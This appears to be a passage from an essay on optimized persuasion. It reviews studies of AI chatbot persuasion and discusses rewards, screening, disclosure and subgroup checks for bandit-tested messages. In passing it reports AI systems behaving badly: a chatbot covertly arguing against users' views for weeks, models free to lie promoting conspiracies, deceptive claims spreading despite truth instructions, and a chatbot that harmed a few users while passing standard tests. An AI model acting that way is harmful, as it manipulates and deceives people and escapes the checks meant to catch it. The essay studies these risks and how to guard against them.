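A conversation with a language model can change opinions much more than a better choice of ad. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, the AI models moved opinion by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They beat elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate experiment with a £1 bonus, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, and canvassers by 7 pence.

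The best of five political ads, by contrast, beat an average one by about 0.27 points. The subjects differ, though, and people may change their minds more easily about an unfamiliar policy than about a well-known candidate. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes a large earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which conversations with AI moved opinions about policies by around 10 points. That was 41 to 52 percent more than a single written message did, so a message alone would have moved them by about 7. Much of the gap between chatbots and campaign videos may therefore come from the subject and the arguments, and only part of it from the conversation.

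The chatbot's effect on support for candidates is smaller. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, roughly four times the average effect of earlier presidential ads in surveys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading AI models outperformed standard campaign ads in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses.

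The AI models' advantage over people seems to come from how much information they can deliver. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the models to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. A bandit can't add a new fact when a reader raises an objection.

Even these large effects mostly faded. When the researchers surveyed people again, usually about ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations disappeared within about five months.

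A chatbot also needs people to talk with it about the subject. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 people used one of three chatbots:

1. The first covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, for eight weeks.
2. The second was an ordinary chatbot.
3. The third was also ordinary, but each person had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

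The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. One likely reason is that people seldom brought up the policy on their own, so the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

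The advantage of chatbots shrinks once the cost of finding willing listeners is included. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) counts both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. As Simon reports its estimates, a chatbot would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, a saving of 25 to 52 percent. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, a rich campaign that tested its ordinary ads saved at least 25 percent per vote. The two studies count votes differently, but the comparison suggests that simple testing and a much more sophisticated persuader can save a campaign similar amounts.

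Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence yet that AI's persuasive power carries over from studies to the real world. This lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because campaigns and covert influence operations rarely publish their results.

If attention is the main obstacle, a weak optimizer may do more harm by attracting people than by persuading them. Suppose one person in a hundred accepts an invitation to talk with a political chatbot. A bandit that chose a better invitation might raise that rate by 17 percent, the gain from a four-headline test at Upworthy's scale. This would increase total persuasion about as much as making the chatbot 17 percent more persuasive.

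### Choosing the reward

The most direct way to change what a bandit selects is to change its reward. Suppose that a website shows each of two offers for a credit card to 100,000 people. One falsely says they are "pre-approved", and the other honestly says they have excellent odds. These invented figures show what might happen:

| | "Pre-approved" | "Excellent odds" |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 2,400 | 2,000 |
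| Rejected | 800 | 500 |
| Approved | 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Approved minus rejected | 800 | 1,000 |

The false offer wins whether the reward is applications or approved cards. It brings 100 more approvals than the honest offer but 300 more rejections, so the honest offer wins only if each rejection subtracts more than a third of an approval's value from the reward. A company that counts the harm but gives it less weight than that will make the same choice as one that ignores it.

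The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. Offer-Westort and colleagues' chatbot experiment rewarded reductions in the sharing of false information and found messages that reduced it. But in Milli and colleagues' study, ranking tweets by users' stated wishes barely reduced attacks on the other side. Neither study shows that a publisher could get fewer deceptive winning headlines by changing a bandit's reward.

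Asking people whether a message misled them probably won't work either. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in the conversations they studied and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely linked to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. A reward based on readers' trust could therefore favour a convincing falsehood, so someone other than the reader has to check the facts.

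### Screening the candidates

A plain bandit can't show a headline that an editor has removed from the pool, so its output is easier to screen than that of a chatbot, which writes new text in every conversation. The screening doesn't have to be perfect to stop a misleading style from spreading.

In the earlier example of writers who copy winners, a trait that raises clicks by 14 percent wins about 42 percent of four-way tests instead of 25. While the trait is rare, its share of the pool therefore grows by a factor of about 1.7 each month. If editors remove a fraction c of the headlines with the trait before testing, the growth factor becomes

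$$1.7\times(1-c)$$

This value is below 1 when c is more than about 40 percent, so the trait dies out even though editors miss many examples. The calculation assumes editors miss headlines at random. If they always miss the same kind of deception, such as true statements arranged to mislead, that kind will keep spreading as if there were no screening.

The best evidence that restricting content can work comes from chatbots. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the theory, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

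An instruction to be truthful may not prevent deception when a model is trained on people's responses. In El and Zou's experiments, deceptive claims usually became more common even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the truth. If a system keeps learning from clicks, somebody needs to keep checking what it writes.

Disclosure is another option. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a label telling people they were talking with an AI to a notice telling them it was trying to persuade them. The label made little difference, but the notice reduced the AI's persuasive effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI was persuasive, so the reduction might be smaller elsewhere. It's also unclear whether a notice on a headline would help, because people glance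 at a headline for a second or two and many would never read the notice.

### Checking small groups

A company can choose a sensible reward, screen its messages and still harm a small group. Suppose one person in a thousand normally runs into debt each month, and a new loan advertisement raises this to 1.1 in a thousand. If ten million people see the ad, about 1,000 more of them will run into debt. By the rule of thumb for test sizes, the company would need to test each version on about 1.6 million people to detect the increase.

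If all the extra harm falls on 5 percent of the audience, the rate in that group triples, from one in a thousand to three in a thousand. Detecting this would take about 8,000 members of the group per version, so each version would have to reach about 160,000 people. Measuring harm across the whole audience would take ten times as many.

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that harmed only a few users and still passed standard tests, which is another reason to check small groups for harm. But finding such harm helps only if the company then stops using a profitable message, and there is little evidence on how often companies would.

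The company also has to know which people to compare. It can't learn this from a plain bandit's records, so it would have to collect the information separately, for example by surveying a random sample of people who saw each version about their circumstances and what happened to them. Checking many groups will produce some false alarms, so the company should test any apparent harm again with new people.
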